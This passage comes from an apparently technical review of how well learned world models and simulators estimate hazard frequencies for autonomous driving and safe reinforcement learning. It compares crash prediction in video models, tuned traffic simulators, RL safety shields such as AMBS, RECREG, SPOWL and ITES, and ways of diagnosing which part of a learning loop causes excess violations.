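|---|---|---|
| Real crashes that the model shows | 9 | 86 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 7,992 |
| Imagined crash frequency | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Real crash frequency when the model shows no crash | 0.093% | 0.015% |

Both models overstate the total, Vista by a factor of 20 and the neutral model by a factor of 81, yet Vista misses 91 of the 100 crashes. A model can therefore overestimate danger on average while underestimating it in nearly every situation that leads to a crash. If we judged the two models by the total alone, we would wrongly choose Vista.

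The last row of the table matters most for a shield that lets an action through when the model shows no crash. With Vista, the remaining risk is 0.093%, almost the same as the 0.1% without any model. With the neutral model, the risk is about a sixth of that, but the shield also blocks about 8% of harmless actions.

Vista would predict the correct total number of crashes if about 2.2% of situations ended in one, because its false alarms would then equal the crashes it misses. The neutral model's total would be correct at about 36%, close to the share of crashes in its training data. A model trained on a mix with 41% crashes will tend to predict too many where only 0.1% of situations end in one.

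If the model output a crash probability for each scene, and those probabilities were calibrated for the training mix, we could correct them by dividing the odds by about 700. A predicted risk of 8% would become about 1 in 8,000. But this correction assumes that the crashes and safe clips in the training data are typical of real ones. It also needs a probability for each scene, and the study generated only one video per scene, which isn't enough to estimate one. Recall would be about 86% whether the model generated a crash 86% of the time in every scene that ended in one, or always did so in 86% of those scenes and never in the rest.

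These calculations are rough because the samples are small. The 8% false alarm rate is four clips out of 50, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%. The neutral model's imagined frequency could therefore be anywhere in about the same range. Vista's 2% is a single clip, so the difference between the two false alarm rates could be due to chance. The difference in recall is much too large to be due to chance, but it applies only to predictions that start half a second before a crash.

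The value of 1 in 1,000 for p is also an assumption, and it is plausible only for situations that are already tense. At 30 miles per hour, a million miles contain 30 million four-second stretches, so if ordinary driving produces about one crash per million miles, p would be about 1 in 30 million. A false alarm rate of 1% would then overstate the crash frequency by a factor of 300,000. The 100 nuScenes clips are far too few to show whether the true false alarm rate is low enough.

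### Eleven models and 200 ordinary recordings

The accident study looks at a few seconds before known crashes. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu and colleagues tested models on ordinary driving, using the rank test described earlier. They took a two-second clip of front-camera video from each of 200 drives, along with the six seconds that followed. Eleven video models each continued every clip 16 times, producing 35,200 videos.

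One program measured both the real and the generated videos, for quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead after four seconds or the distance the camera car had covered. The real videos first went through each model's own compression and decompression so that they had the same visual flaws as the generated ones. Against laser measurements, the program's median error for the gap was 1.3 metres.

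If a model were correct, the real value would fall outside the range of its 16 generated values in 11.8% of cases. The real value fell outside that range in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, and in 61% for the worst, DriveLaW-Video, so all eleven models were too certain about what would happen next.

A range can miss the real value because it is too narrow or in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues measure the spread by dividing the average difference between two generated values by the average difference between a generated value and the real one. This ratio is 1 for a correct model and was between 0.36 and 0.79 for these eleven. Orbis 2 had a ratio of 0.76. If its values were centred correctly and followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be about 64% of the real one.

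Underestimating the spread matters much more for rare events than for common ones. Suppose the gap to the vehicle ahead is normally distributed with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 8 metres, and a value below zero counts as a crash. The crash probability is then about 0.6%. A model with the right average but only 64% of the spread would put it at about 0.005%, more than a hundred times too low. Real gaps do not follow a normal distribution that closely, so the example only shows how quickly the error grows towards the extremes.

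Five models had a significant skew in the gap to a moving vehicle ahead, meaning that the gaps they generated were mostly too large or mostly too small. Epona and DrivingWorld made the gap too large, which makes the situation look safer than it is, while VaViM, Wan2.1-VACE and Vista made it too small. But when the vehicle ahead was braking or had already stopped, Vista's gaps were too large. Vista therefore made the dangerous situation look safer than it was, and an average over both situations would hide part of this error.

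The largest errors were in the camera car's motion. Five models got the distance it covered wrong in at least 70% of cases, and five reached their full error within 0.8 seconds, which means they started with the wrong speed. In Vista's predictions, the car moved too little. This fits the accident study, where Vista's imagined car often slowed down or stopped before the collision, although Vista received the car's path in that study and only a single image in this one.

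Liu and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, measuring program and main analysis before they measured any of the test videos. This guarded against reporting only the striking results from the many things one could measure in a video. They also ran the analysis with a generated video in place of the real one, and the excess of missed values disappeared, as it should. They added the spread ratio after seeing the results, so it describes the models but was not one of the planned tests.

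An overconfident model can still be informative. Nine of the eleven models had better proper scores than a forecast that ignores the scene and draws from past recordings, while Vista and VaViM had worse ones. Orbis 2's error was 56% lower than the forecast's.

These tests don't measure crashes directly, and the program could not reliably measure time to collision for most of the models. Drawing conclusions about crashes from gaps is risky because drivers resolve many close encounters safely. Li and colleagues consider such near-miss measures reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. The models also received no planned actions, so the benchmark measures how well they predict what will happen next, but not how well they predict the effect of braking or driving on.

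### Simulators tuned to the recorded crash rate

Learned traffic simulators predict only where each vehicle will be, without generating images. They are the only models in this section that come close to a recorded crash rate. Yan and colleagues built one called NeuralNDE for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, there were 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, about 3% more than the real rate of 1.21.

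The agreement is the result of tuning. Left to itself, the network that predicts the vehicles' movements causes far too many crashes, because it has seen hardly any dangerous situations and small errors in position are enough to make two vehicles collide. NeuralNDE therefore checks each step before carrying it out. If the predicted positions overlap, it lets the crash happen with a certain probability, and otherwise a second network pushes the vehicles apart. Yan and colleagues set this probability by running the simulation, comparing the crash rate with the recorded one, and adjusting:

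new probability = old probability × recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate

If an acceptance probability of 20% produces four times too many crashes, the next attempt uses 5%. The researchers repeat this until the rates agree, then set a separate probability for each type of crash, such as rear-end or sideswipe, so the mix of types also matches the police reports.

The 3% difference therefore shows that the tuning worked, not that the model successfully predicted the crash rate. Measuring the real rate with a standard error of 3% would also take about 1,100 recorded crashes. NeuralNDE also closely reproduced the severity of crashes and the distances between vehicles in near misses, which is better evidence because the tuning did not target these quantities. But these statistics cover the whole roundabout, so they do not show whether the modeled risk is correct in a particular encounter.

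Suppose half of all cars enter the roundabout on a dry road and half on a wet one. Out of every million entries, 10 end in a crash when the road is dry and 90 when it is wet. A network that does not distinguish wet roads from dry ones predicts 5,000 crashes per million entries for both. The tuning multiplies both figures by 1%, so the simulator produces 50 in each case. The total is right, but the simulator overstates the risk on a dry road by a factor of five and understates it on a wet road by almost half. Nothing in this simulator would teach a car to slow down on wet roads.

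Li and colleagues describe a related problem. Simulators usually vary physical conditions such as road grip and visibility independently, but in reality these often worsen together. Suppose a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking each occur in 1% of driving. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a million cases. If they occur only in rain, which falls 5% of the time, and each affects a fifth of rainy driving independently of the others, they coincide once in 2,500 cases. A simulator that treats them as independent across all driving would then produce the combination 400 times too rarely, even if it has each frequency right.

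The tuning also applies only to the drivers in the recordings. Such a simulator is usually used to test a new automated driver, and hazard frequency depends on the driver's policy. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently around an automated car, which could require further changes to NeuralNDE. The recorded crash rate cannot show whether the simulator is still accurate once the new driver joins the traffic.

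### Newer simulators and the crashes they leave out

Some newer work also uses crash rates as an input. The basic driving rules in the simulator from *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) never lead to a crash, so the researchers give each simulated vehicle a probability of ignoring its surroundings for a while. For testing, they multiply the probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000 and correct for the increase with importance sampling, so the result can be no more accurate than the original probabilities.

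Simulators that learn from recordings without such tuning still produce many collisions, whereas Vista and GEM left out crashes that were about to happen. On the nuPlan driving dataset, the collision measure for *AutoWorld* (2026) was 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method. This is a clear improvement, since human drivers rarely collide. But having fewer false collisions does not show that the remaining ones occur in the right situations, and a method that prevented every collision would score best while predicting no danger.

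The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used benchmark, has a similar weakness. A simulator continues each recorded scene 32 times. The official program then compares these continuations with what really happened (*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, 2026). The score reflects how probable the recorded continuation is under the simulated ones, and it covers the time to a collision, the distance to the nearest object and the likelihood of a collision (*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, 2026). If none of the recordings contains a crash, a simulator that never produces one does best on the collision part. Thirty-two continuations are also too few to reveal rare hazards. If the true risk of a crash were 1 in 1,000 in each continuation, all 32 would be free of crashes 97% of the time.

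Even the number of collisions in the recordings is uncertain, because errors in detecting stationary vehicles can make them appear to overlap. For this reason, *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* counts only moving vehicles in some of its measures.

Developers have also built larger and more varied simulations. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025) simulates whole trips through a city, with vehicles that appear and disappear and traffic lights that change. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, presented a world model that generates camera images and laser measurements of scenes such as a tornado, a flooded street or a reckless driver leaving the road. A company spokeswoman told TTNews that the model lets Waymo explore situations its cars have never encountered.

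Such scenes are useful for finding out how a car would react to a danger, however rare the danger is. The neutral model from the accident study can also generate dangers on request. When the researchers prescribed a new path for another vehicle, the generated vehicle moved sideways by about 96% of the prescribed distance. But the tester decides how often such a vehicle appears. To turn the results into a hazard frequency, the tester needs to know how often the situation occurs on real roads, and the logs of a fleet that has never encountered it can only provide an upper limit on that frequency.

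## What happens when the estimates steer exploration

During safe exploration, the robot avoids steps that the world model predicts to be dangerous, so the model's predictions, including wrong ones, affect the data it later trains on. This could not happen with the recordings in the last section, which were made before anyone tested a model on them.

### Blocking actions above a risk limit

A shield has to look ahead, and early shields needed a ready-made model of the environment to do so. Bounded prescience shielding, for example, runs the Atari emulator. It may have to try every path, so it looks only about five steps ahead. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaced the emulator with a world model that the agent learns as it plays. The agent only needs labels showing whether the current state breaks a safety rule, such as not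 crashing the car.

Their improved version, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), repeats the following steps. The agent plays and records images, rewards and violations. DreamerV3 uses this log to fit a world model with an extra output that predicts cost. The agent then uses imagined rollouts to train a task policy, which maximises reward, and a safe policy, which ignores reward and minimises cost. Before each real action, the shield checks the task policy with imagined rollouts, as described in the theory section. If too many contain a violation, the safe policy chooses the action instead.

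This shield is cautious by design. Goodall and Belardinelli subtract a nine-point margin for error from the 10% limit, so the shield blocks any action whose estimated risk is above 1%. It may therefore block actions whose true risk is anywhere between 1% and 10%. In the earlier paper, they point out that one could add the margin instead. The shield would then allow actions with an estimated risk of up to 19% and would rarely block a permissible one.

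The table shows the number of violations in ten million training steps. The agent with priced cost uses the same world model but has no shield. Its training subtracts predicted cost from reward.

| Game | No safety measure | Priced cost | AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
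| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations by 97% in Kung-Fu Master but by only 21% in Enduro, a driving game where the rule is not to crash. Two agents without a world model or a shield did slightly better in Enduro, with 129,012 and 108,000 violations. Goodall and Belardinelli ran each agent only once per game, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

These totals do not show whether the shield kept the risk of a violation within its limit of 10% over 30 steps. Ten million steps contain about 333,000 stretches of that length, so at exactly 10% risk, about 33,000 of them would contain a violation. If each crash lasted four steps, Enduro's 132,147 violations would amount to about 33,000 crashes, which is consistent with the limit. If most crashes lasted one step and were spread out, the real risk was far above it. To find out, one would have to compare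 the predicted risks with how often violations occurred.

### Relying on a backup policy

AMBS estimates the risk of continuing with the task policy, whereas *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then switching to a backup policy, which the agent trains to be as safe as possible. If a robot is walking towards the stairwell, AMBS may stop it early, while RECREG lets it continue as long as the backup policy could still turn it around. The robot can therefore explore more, but its safety depends on the model being right about what the backup policy can do.

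RECREG gives each step its own risk limit, and these limits add up to at most the total risk allowed. According to the main theorem, the total risk stays within this budget if the backup policy's risk is within it at the start and the shield's estimates are correct.

As stated, the theorem's bound can be too low by up to a factor of two. Suppose the budget is 5% for 100 steps, or 0.05% per step. The robot first has to cross a wet doorstep, which carries a 4% risk even under the backup policy. After that, standing still carries no risk. The shield leaves the doorstep to the backup policy. The task policy then proposes 99 steps with a risk of just under 0.05% each, and the shield allows them all. The total risk is about 8.6%, although all the theorem's conditions hold. A weaker bound does hold, in which the total risk is at most the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the step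 limits.

In small environments, RECREG can also run with the true transition probabilities, which provides a baseline for measuring how much estimation errors worsen the results. The table compares this version with one that builds a world model by counting transitions and one that learns the risk of each action without a world model. The limit in both games is a 1% risk of a violation per episode.

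| | Mini Pacman: reward | Mini Pacman: unsafe episodes | Colour Bomb: reward | Colour Bomb: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 0.99 | 60.4% | 32.7 | 100% |
| True probabilities | 0.995 | 0.3% | 26.3 | 0.3% |
| Learned world model | 0.06 | 1.6% | 23.2 | 0.4% |
| Risk learned directly | 0.91 | 10.6% | 26.5 | 2.1% |

With the true probabilities, the agent collects nearly all the reward in Mini Pacman and almost never breaks the rule. With a learned world model, it is nearly as safe but earns almost no reward, which suggests that its shield blocks far more actions than necessary. The agent that learns the risk directly earns most of the reward but exceeds the limit tenfold. An agent can therefore earn high reward safely in this task, and the losses come from having to learn.

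Goodall and Belardinelli write that RECREG matches the theoretical limit in almost all cases, with exceptions mostly in larger environments. In their tables, each of the two learning versions averages within the limit in five of nine tasks, and some of the other averages miss it by less than the stated error.

For images, RECREG uses DreamerV3 and 512 imagined rollouts, like AMBS, with a limit of 1% for every step. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, these limits add up to 1,000%, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The listed settings also include an error margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, which would take about 106,000 rollouts by the paper's formula.

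The next table gives the percentage of steps with a violation and, in brackets, the reward. In the first three tasks, from the Safety Gym benchmark, a simulated robot has to reach goals without entering hazardous areas. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One version of the safety rule forbids being hit, running out of oxygen and surfacing without a diver. The other requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

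| Task | No safety measure | Priced cost | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 5.6 (22.2) | 1.1 (19.1) | 0.4 (16.7) | 0.5 (17.3) |
| PointGoal2 | 18.8 (20.6) | 3.4 (12.7) | 1.3 (6.4) | 2.1 (7.9) |
| CarGoal1 | 8.4 (17.4) | 4.4 (11.2) | 0.6 (7.3) | 0.4 (7.6) |
| Seaquest, hits and oxygen | 0.053 (2,440) | 0.098 (706) | 0.042 (2,350) | 0.044 (3,140) |
| Seaquest, 30-step deadline | 0.179 (2,440) | 0.019 (580) | 0.020 (2,480) | 0.025 (2,700) |

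In Safety Gym, both shields reduce violations by about 90%, but in PointGoal2 they lose more than 60% of the reward. AMBS has the lower violation rate in four of the five tasks, though the differences are within the stated errors. RECREG earns slightly more reward in all five, which is consistent with its shield intervening later.

### Putting a price on predicted cost

Another method trains the policy to avoid cost instead of overriding it. Training subtracts the predicted cost, times a multiplier, from the reward. It raises the multiplier while the predicted cost exceeds a limit and lowers it afterwards. The priced-cost agents in the tables above use this method, and their results vary widely. In Kung-Fu Master, the priced-cost agent broke the rules more often than an agent with no safety measure. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that fluctuating penalties explain the method's weaker results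 in Safety Gym.

LAMBDA (2022) takes the model's uncertainty into account when training the policy. SafeDreamer (2024) adds a planner with a fixed limit on predicted cost. Over several rounds, the planner generates new action sequences similar to the most rewarding ones within the limit.

Latyshev and colleagues investigated why such a limit is hard to choose. If the planner adds up the predicted cost of only the next three steps, the estimates are too low early in training because the log contains few hazards. The agent learns quickly but often detects danger too late. Even a limit of one violation per three steps would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

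The planner can instead use an estimate of long-term cost, but this causes the opposite problem. The estimate is high at first because the untrained policy is unsafe, so the planner finds hardly any action sequences below the limit, and the agent learns little until the estimate drops. A higher limit lets the agent explore sooner but leads to many more violations. Even an accurate estimate can therefore delay learning if it describes an unsafe policy that the agent is about to improve.

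SPOWL plans without a fixed cost limit. It trains a cautious policy with a multiplier on cost, then simulates what this policy would do over the next three steps. The planner keeps only action sequences whose predicted reward and cost are both at least as good as the averages from these simulations. Before the agent acts, SPOWL compares the planned action with the policy's own choice, and uses the plan only if its predicted reward is at least as high and its predicted cost is no higher.

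Some errors in the size of the estimates don't change the planner's choices. If the model halved every predicted cost, the standard would halve too, and the planner would pick the same sequences. The cautious policy is more sensitive to these errors because its training compares the predicted cost with a fixed number. If every predicted cost were halved, the policy could incur twice as much real cost before the multiplier rose.

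The table shows the average cost per 1,000 steps over five million training steps, with the final reward in brackets. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, a planner with no safety measure.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 51.5 (27.5) | 16.0 (12.0) | 13.3 (26.9) |
| PointButton1 | 121.9 (33.4) | 15.9 (0.1) | 26.9 (10.0) |
| CarGoal1 | 56.3 (34.8) | 12.7 (6.6) | 11.3 (31.3) |
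| AntGoal1 | 68.2 (61.0) | 21.8 (0.2) | 27.5 (38.9) |

SPOWL earns more reward than SafeDreamer across all seven tasks, but SafeDreamer has the lower cost during training in five of them. SafeDreamer could not collect data properly in AntGoal1 because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the ant's episodes can end sooner.

SPOWL is much safer after training than during it. In PointGoal1, the trained agent incurs a cost of 1.5 per episode. During training, the average cost was 13.3 per thousand steps, or about 66,500 over five million steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps, as Goodall and Belardinelli specify for this benchmark, the training average was about nine times the trained agent's cost. Latyshev and colleagues call these early violations the main obstacle to using the system in the real world.

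### A cost model that starts out missing most hazards

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also measured how well their model identified hazards during training. In their system, ITES, a high-level policy chooses a nearby subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy tries to reach it. A cost model estimates how likely each subgoal is to be safe. To train the low-level policy, ITES uses a world model to predict the policy's path, picks one future step at random and passes the predicted position to the cost model. ITES penalises the policy if the cost model predicts that the position is unsafe.

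In the main test, a four-legged robot called an ant has to walk through a maze, and each step too close to a wall has a cost of 1. The ant has no sensors for walls, so it can learn which positions are dangerous only from experience. Training starts with 30,000 random steps, or 60 full-length episodes. After that, the cost model recognised only 20% to 30% of the hazardous positions in the maze, probably because a randomly moving ant does not get far. The model needed about 500,000 steps to become competent, but the agent was already using it to choose subgoals during that time.

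"Competent" refers to the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Gorbov and colleagues calculated it on 30,000 steps taken by a random policy. The trained ant goes to places that a random one seldom reaches, so a good score does not show that the model is accurate there. Aguilar Martín's board-game models similarly passed a test on random games and then lost to capable opponents.

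The final results were mixed. In the easier, C-shaped maze, the ant reached the goal in 88% of episodes with a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3. The average was below the limit of 25, but if 17.3 is the spread between runs, some runs probably exceeded it. ITES succeeded about as often as a similar hierarchical agent that relied on a multiplier, with 42% fewer violations. In the W-shaped maze, ITES succeeded in 35% of episodes. Its cost of 183 was within the limit of 200, but this still meant the ant spent more than a third of its time too close to a wall.

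ITES's estimates are unsuitable as hazard frequencies, partly because it checks one random step, so training effectively uses the average danger along a path. A path that spends one of its nine steps in the danger zone scores 11%, and a path that stays there throughout scores 100%, although both are certain to meet the hazard.

The cost model also trains on equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, so that it does not fail to detect the rarer kind. If 5% of the recorded states are unsafe, this multiplies the estimated odds of danger by 19, and a true risk of 5% is estimated as 50%. In the maze, every position is either dangerous or not, so the distortion only matters where the model's predictions are uncertain, and it favours caution there by raising the estimated risk. With a random hazard such as slipping on a wet floor, it would distort every estimate.

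### Treating doubt as danger

Early in training, a model can be wrong without any sign of it in a single prediction, so SOOPER, the algorithm from the theory section, adds a penalty for uncertainty. ITES trains several networks to predict the next state. Their disagreement could serve as a similar warning, but ITES discards it by averaging their predictions.

The best level of caution depends on how the system uses the estimate. Latyshev and colleagues tried training SPOWL's cost networks on the lowest, highest or average of several estimates. Using the lowest led to dangerous violations, and using the highest led to overestimates that worsened the solution, so they chose the average. For training the policy, the highest estimate was generally safer than the average, but in PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it reduced the reward without making the agent safer.

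AMBS, by contrast, assumes less danger when its estimates disagree. Its safety critic uses two networks to estimate costs beyond the imagined rollouts, and the shield takes the lower estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli did this to keep the shield from being overly cautious. SPOWL's results suggest that this choice could also cause the shield to miss real danger, although the two systems are too different to compare directly.

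A designer can also set the safety margin from recorded data. Suppose the model underestimated the danger by more than two percentage points in 5% of 1,000 recorded steps. A filter that adds two points to every estimate should then underestimate the danger in about 5% of new steps, provided they resemble the recorded ones. But once the filter starts redirecting the robot, the robot encounters different situations, and the 5% figure may no longer apply.

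RECREG's guarantees have a similar problem. Like the earlier theorem for a model that counts transitions, its theorem for a learned world model requires the agent to try every action in every state a very large number of times. A further theorem, about learning in the long run, requires infinitely many tries. To meet either requirement, the agent would have to step into the stairwell repeatedly, which a working shield prevents.

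### The data that avoidance removes

The robot in the first section never learned that a dark mat was harmless, because it always walked around it. A few unlucky falls can cause the same kind of lasting error. Suppose a shield closes a route if the robot has fallen in more than 5% of its crossings, and first checks this after 20 crossings. A route with a true risk of 3% should stay open, but the robot has a 12% chance of falling there at least twice in 20 crossings, which would make the shield close the route permanently. A route with a true risk of 8% should be closed, but it has a 52% chance of staying open. If it does, the robot keeps using it and collects more data. If the shield checks again after 200 crossings, the chance that the route still passes falls to 7%.

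Over time, the estimates for the open routes become accurate, but the errors for the closed ones remain. A test on the robot's recent log would not reveal these errors, because the log only contains crossings of open routes.

RECREG's training can make such an error last longer. When the shield blocks an action, the task policy learns that this action is worth nothing. Goodall and Belardinelli do this because the policy might otherwise keep proposing dangerous actions with a high expected reward. But the policy also learns to avoid harmless actions that the shield blocks by mistake. Even if the shield's estimate later improved, the policy would rarely propose those actions again.

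Avoiding danger also leaves fewer real violations in the training data. The image-based version of RECREG keeps up to a million steps for training. At its violation rate for the 30-step deadline in Seaquest, a million steps would include about 250 violations, compared with about 1,800 for the agent without a safety measure. If new steps replace the oldest ones, as is usual, the violations from early training eventually disappear. An agent that avoids danger very well might then lose its ability to recognize it, start to underestimate it and run into it again.

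Researchers have tried several ways to make up for the missing cases. ITES trains on an equal mix of safe and unsafe states, which uses the recorded hazards more often but adds no new ones. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting from existing recordings or expert demonstrations, since a shield that learns from scratch offers little protection early on. For example, someone could walk the robot safely around the room for a few hours to teach it what the floor and walls look like and which routes are safe. But the recordings would contain no falls, so they would have the same survivorship bias as the driving logs.

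The small-environment version of RECREG can generate some missing cases without any risk. Many of its safety rules depend on the past. Suppose a robot must return to its charger within 20 steps of leaving it, so the agent tracks its position and the number of steps since it left. If it steps away from the charger with the count at 5, the agent can work out that the same step at 19 would have broken the rule, and add that case to its training data without ever being late. In a grid world whose rule requires tracking 22 such conditions, the agent learned more slowly and was less safe without these extra cases. The method works because the designers know the rule exactly, but it cannot show what would have happened under different physical conditions, such as on a wet floor when the recorded one was dry.

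### Whether few violations mean good estimates

Most of these experiments count violations, but a low count does not prove that an agent has a good model of danger. The strongest evidence for a link is that some agents are both safe and successful. In CarGoal1, SPOWL ends up with 90% of TD-MPC2's reward and only 2% of its safety cost. It could not have done this by standing still, so some part of the system must be able to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. The Mini Pacman results also support a link, since only the agent with the true probabilities combined a high reward with a risk below the limit.

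A low number of violations is much weaker evidence when the agent also earns little reward. Gorbov and colleagues note that several of the agents they compared with ITES had low costs in the maze mainly because they did not move. SafeDreamer's final cost in AntGoal1 was zero, but its reward was almost zero too. RECREG with a learned world model did little better in Mini Pacman.

Sometimes the task itself keeps violations low. In Seaquest, an agent that plays well avoids being hit or running out of oxygen, so even without a safety measure it broke the rule against these in only 0.053% of steps. RECREG's risk estimates therefore account for little of its low rate of 0.044%. The overlap between playing well and staying safe may also explain why AMBS raised the best score from 4,860 to 145,550.

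An agent may be both safe and successful even if its estimates only rank its options correctly. SPOWL's planner would choose the same sequences if all its cost estimates were half as large, so its success is little evidence that the estimates are the right size. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two routes, but an engineer deciding whether a robot's risk of falling is below 1 in 1,000 needs an accurate estimate of the risk itself.

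The robot's log can't show whether the shield's risk estimates are accurate, because the shield changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it estimates a 20% risk of a fall in each of 1,000 situations, hands control to the backup policy each time, and the robot falls in only five of them. Either the estimate was much too high or the backup policy prevented nearly 200 falls. In a simulator, a tester can return to the same situations and let the task policy continue. With a real robot, the only direct test is to let some of the blocked actions go ahead. If the true risk were 20%, the robot would get through 20 of these actions without a fall only about 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. But if the estimate was right, the test would cause about four falls.

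## Telling a faulty model from a fault elsewhere in the loop

A violation count shows that something in the learning loop is wrong, but not which part. Suppose the robot is allowed to fall in at most 2% of its crossings and falls in 60 of 1,000, or 6%. At least five faults could cause the excess falls.

| Faulty part | What happened before the falls |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | The model predicted that the foot would land ten centimetres from the edge, but it landed on the edge |
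| Cost model | The model correctly predicted a position inside the stairwell, but the cost model scored it as harmless |
| Multiplier | The predicted risk was right, but its price was so low that saving eight seconds outweighed it |
| Planner | The model rated the route by the wall correctly, but the planner never considered that route |
| Shield | The alarm was correct, but it came when the robot could no longer stop |

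Each fault needs a different repair. More data may correct the dynamics model or the cost model, but it won't fix a shield that intervenes too late. Raising the multiplier makes the robot avoid risks it already predicts. It doesn't help if the cost model assigns zero cost to a fall, because the multiplied cost is still zero.

### Finding the earliest wrong output

Wang and colleagues divide the loop into six stages: data and observations, the estimated state, predicted futures, evaluation and planning, executed actions, and feedback. They attribute a failure to the earliest stage whose output is wrong and do not count the errors that follow from it as separate causes. Suppose the log contains no steps on a wet floor, so the model underestimates the risk of slipping, the planner chooses the wet route, and the robot falls. The fault lies in the data, although the prediction and the plan were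 also wrong. If the model predicts the slip correctly but the planner ignores the prediction, the fault lies in planning. If the plan is sound but the motors make the step too long, the fault lies in execution.

The rule also separates a missing penalty from an underestimated one. If the designers never assigned a penalty to knocking over a child, the evaluation is at fault, even if the predictions are accurate. If they did, but the model wrongly predicts that the child will step aside, the prediction is at fault.

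Applied strictly, the rule would almost always place the fault in the data or the model, since every learned model is slightly wrong somewhere. Wang and colleagues' concept of a decision-critical error helps avoid this. An error is decision-critical if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as which plans are allowed or which one ranks as safest. With the halved model from the first section and a 5% limit, only the error on the near route is decision-critical, because it makes a forbidden route look acceptable.

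Wang and colleagues point out that a collision alone cannot reveal which error came first, and that studies of real systems often lack records of the intermediate steps. A full diagnosis needs the observations, the state estimates, the predictions for each action considered, the chosen action, the executed action and the outcome.

A log can easily record the action the robot chose instead of the one it executed. Suppose the robot proposes a step towards the stairwell, the shield stops it, and the log pairs the proposed step with the safe outcome. A model trained on this log learns that stepping towards the stairwell is safe. A later test would show that the model's dynamics are wrong, although the error came from the logging.

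### Splitting the error between costs and dynamics

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) derive an exact formula for how much of a model's error comes from its cost predictions and how much from its dynamics. Their system, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents on imagined rollouts from a world model that also predicts cost. A single multiplier sets the weight given to cost for the whole team, and it rises or falls with the cost of real episodes.

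CA-MAMBA learns from relatively few real interactions. After 100,000 of them, it had a lower cost than two methods without a world model in 23 of 24 StarCraft settings. The better of the two typically needed ten to twenty times as many interactions to match its cost and win rate. But CA-MAMBA met none of the 12 limits that allowed no losses and only 5 of the 12 looser ones. Shmueli and Shperberg wanted to know whether the world model or the multiplier was responsible for the missed limits.

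They compare the expected cost of the same policy in reality and in the model, over H steps from the same starting states:

real cost − imagined cost = sum over t from 0 to H − 1 of γᵗ × (B_c(t) + γ × B_V(t))

Here γ is the discount factor. B_c is the cost model's bias, the average difference between the real cost and the predicted cost for the states and actions that really occur at step t. B_V, the next-step bias, is the model's predicted cost for the rest of the horizon averaged over the real next states, minus the same predicted cost averaged over the predicted next states. This formula gives the error exactly, whereas the simulation lemma only bounds it.

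A two-step example without discounting shows how the split works. After the first step, the robot is on a wet strip 10% of the time, but the dynamics model predicts 4%. From the strip, the second step ends in a fall half the time, but the cost model predicts a cost of 0.4. Nothing else is dangerous, so the real hazard frequency is 5% (0.1 × 0.5) and the imagined one is 1.6% (0.04 × 0.4), a gap of 3.4 percentage points. The cost model contributes 1 point because its prediction is 0.1 too low on the strip, where the robot really is 10% of the time. The dynamics model contributes the other 2.4 points because it underestimates the chance of reaching the strip by 6 points, and the predicted cost there is 0.4.

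This split can miss one fault when another is present. If the cost model predicted no cost on the strip, the gap would be 5 points, and the formula would attribute all of it to the cost model. The next-step bias would be zero because, with no cost predicted anywhere, the predicted future cost would be the same wherever the robot landed. Correcting the cost model would still leave a gap of 3 points, all due to the dynamics. The tester therefore has to repeat the split after each repair.

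In a team, the learned dynamics can also be wrong because they treat connected mishaps as independent. CA-MAMBA draws each agent's next state independently, given the current situation. Suppose two robots carry a table and drop it only if both slip. A hidden wet patch makes both slip in 10% of crossings, and otherwise neither does. A model that gives each robot the correct 10% chance of slipping but draws the two slips independently predicts a dropped table in only 1% of crossings. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the team's transition error (the total variation between real and predicted next states) is at most the sum of the agents' individual errors plus a term for such correlations. In this example, the individual errors are zero and the correlation term is 0.18.

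### Why the safety margin is useless in practice

The formula leads to a safety margin. If a policy's imagined cost is below the limit by at least this margin, its real cost over the same steps is within the limit too. CA-MAMBA imagines 14 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives

margin = 13.1 × ε_c + 83.2 × c_max × ε_P

where ε_c limits the cost model's average bias per step, ε_P limits the average transition error, and c_max is the largest possible cost per step. A transition error has a larger weight because it affects the predicted cost of all remaining steps.

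No model can be wrong by more than 13.1 × c_max, the discounted total if every step had the largest possible cost. The margin exceeds this limit when the transition error is above 0.16, since 83.2 × 0.16 is about 13.3, and it then adds no further guarantee.

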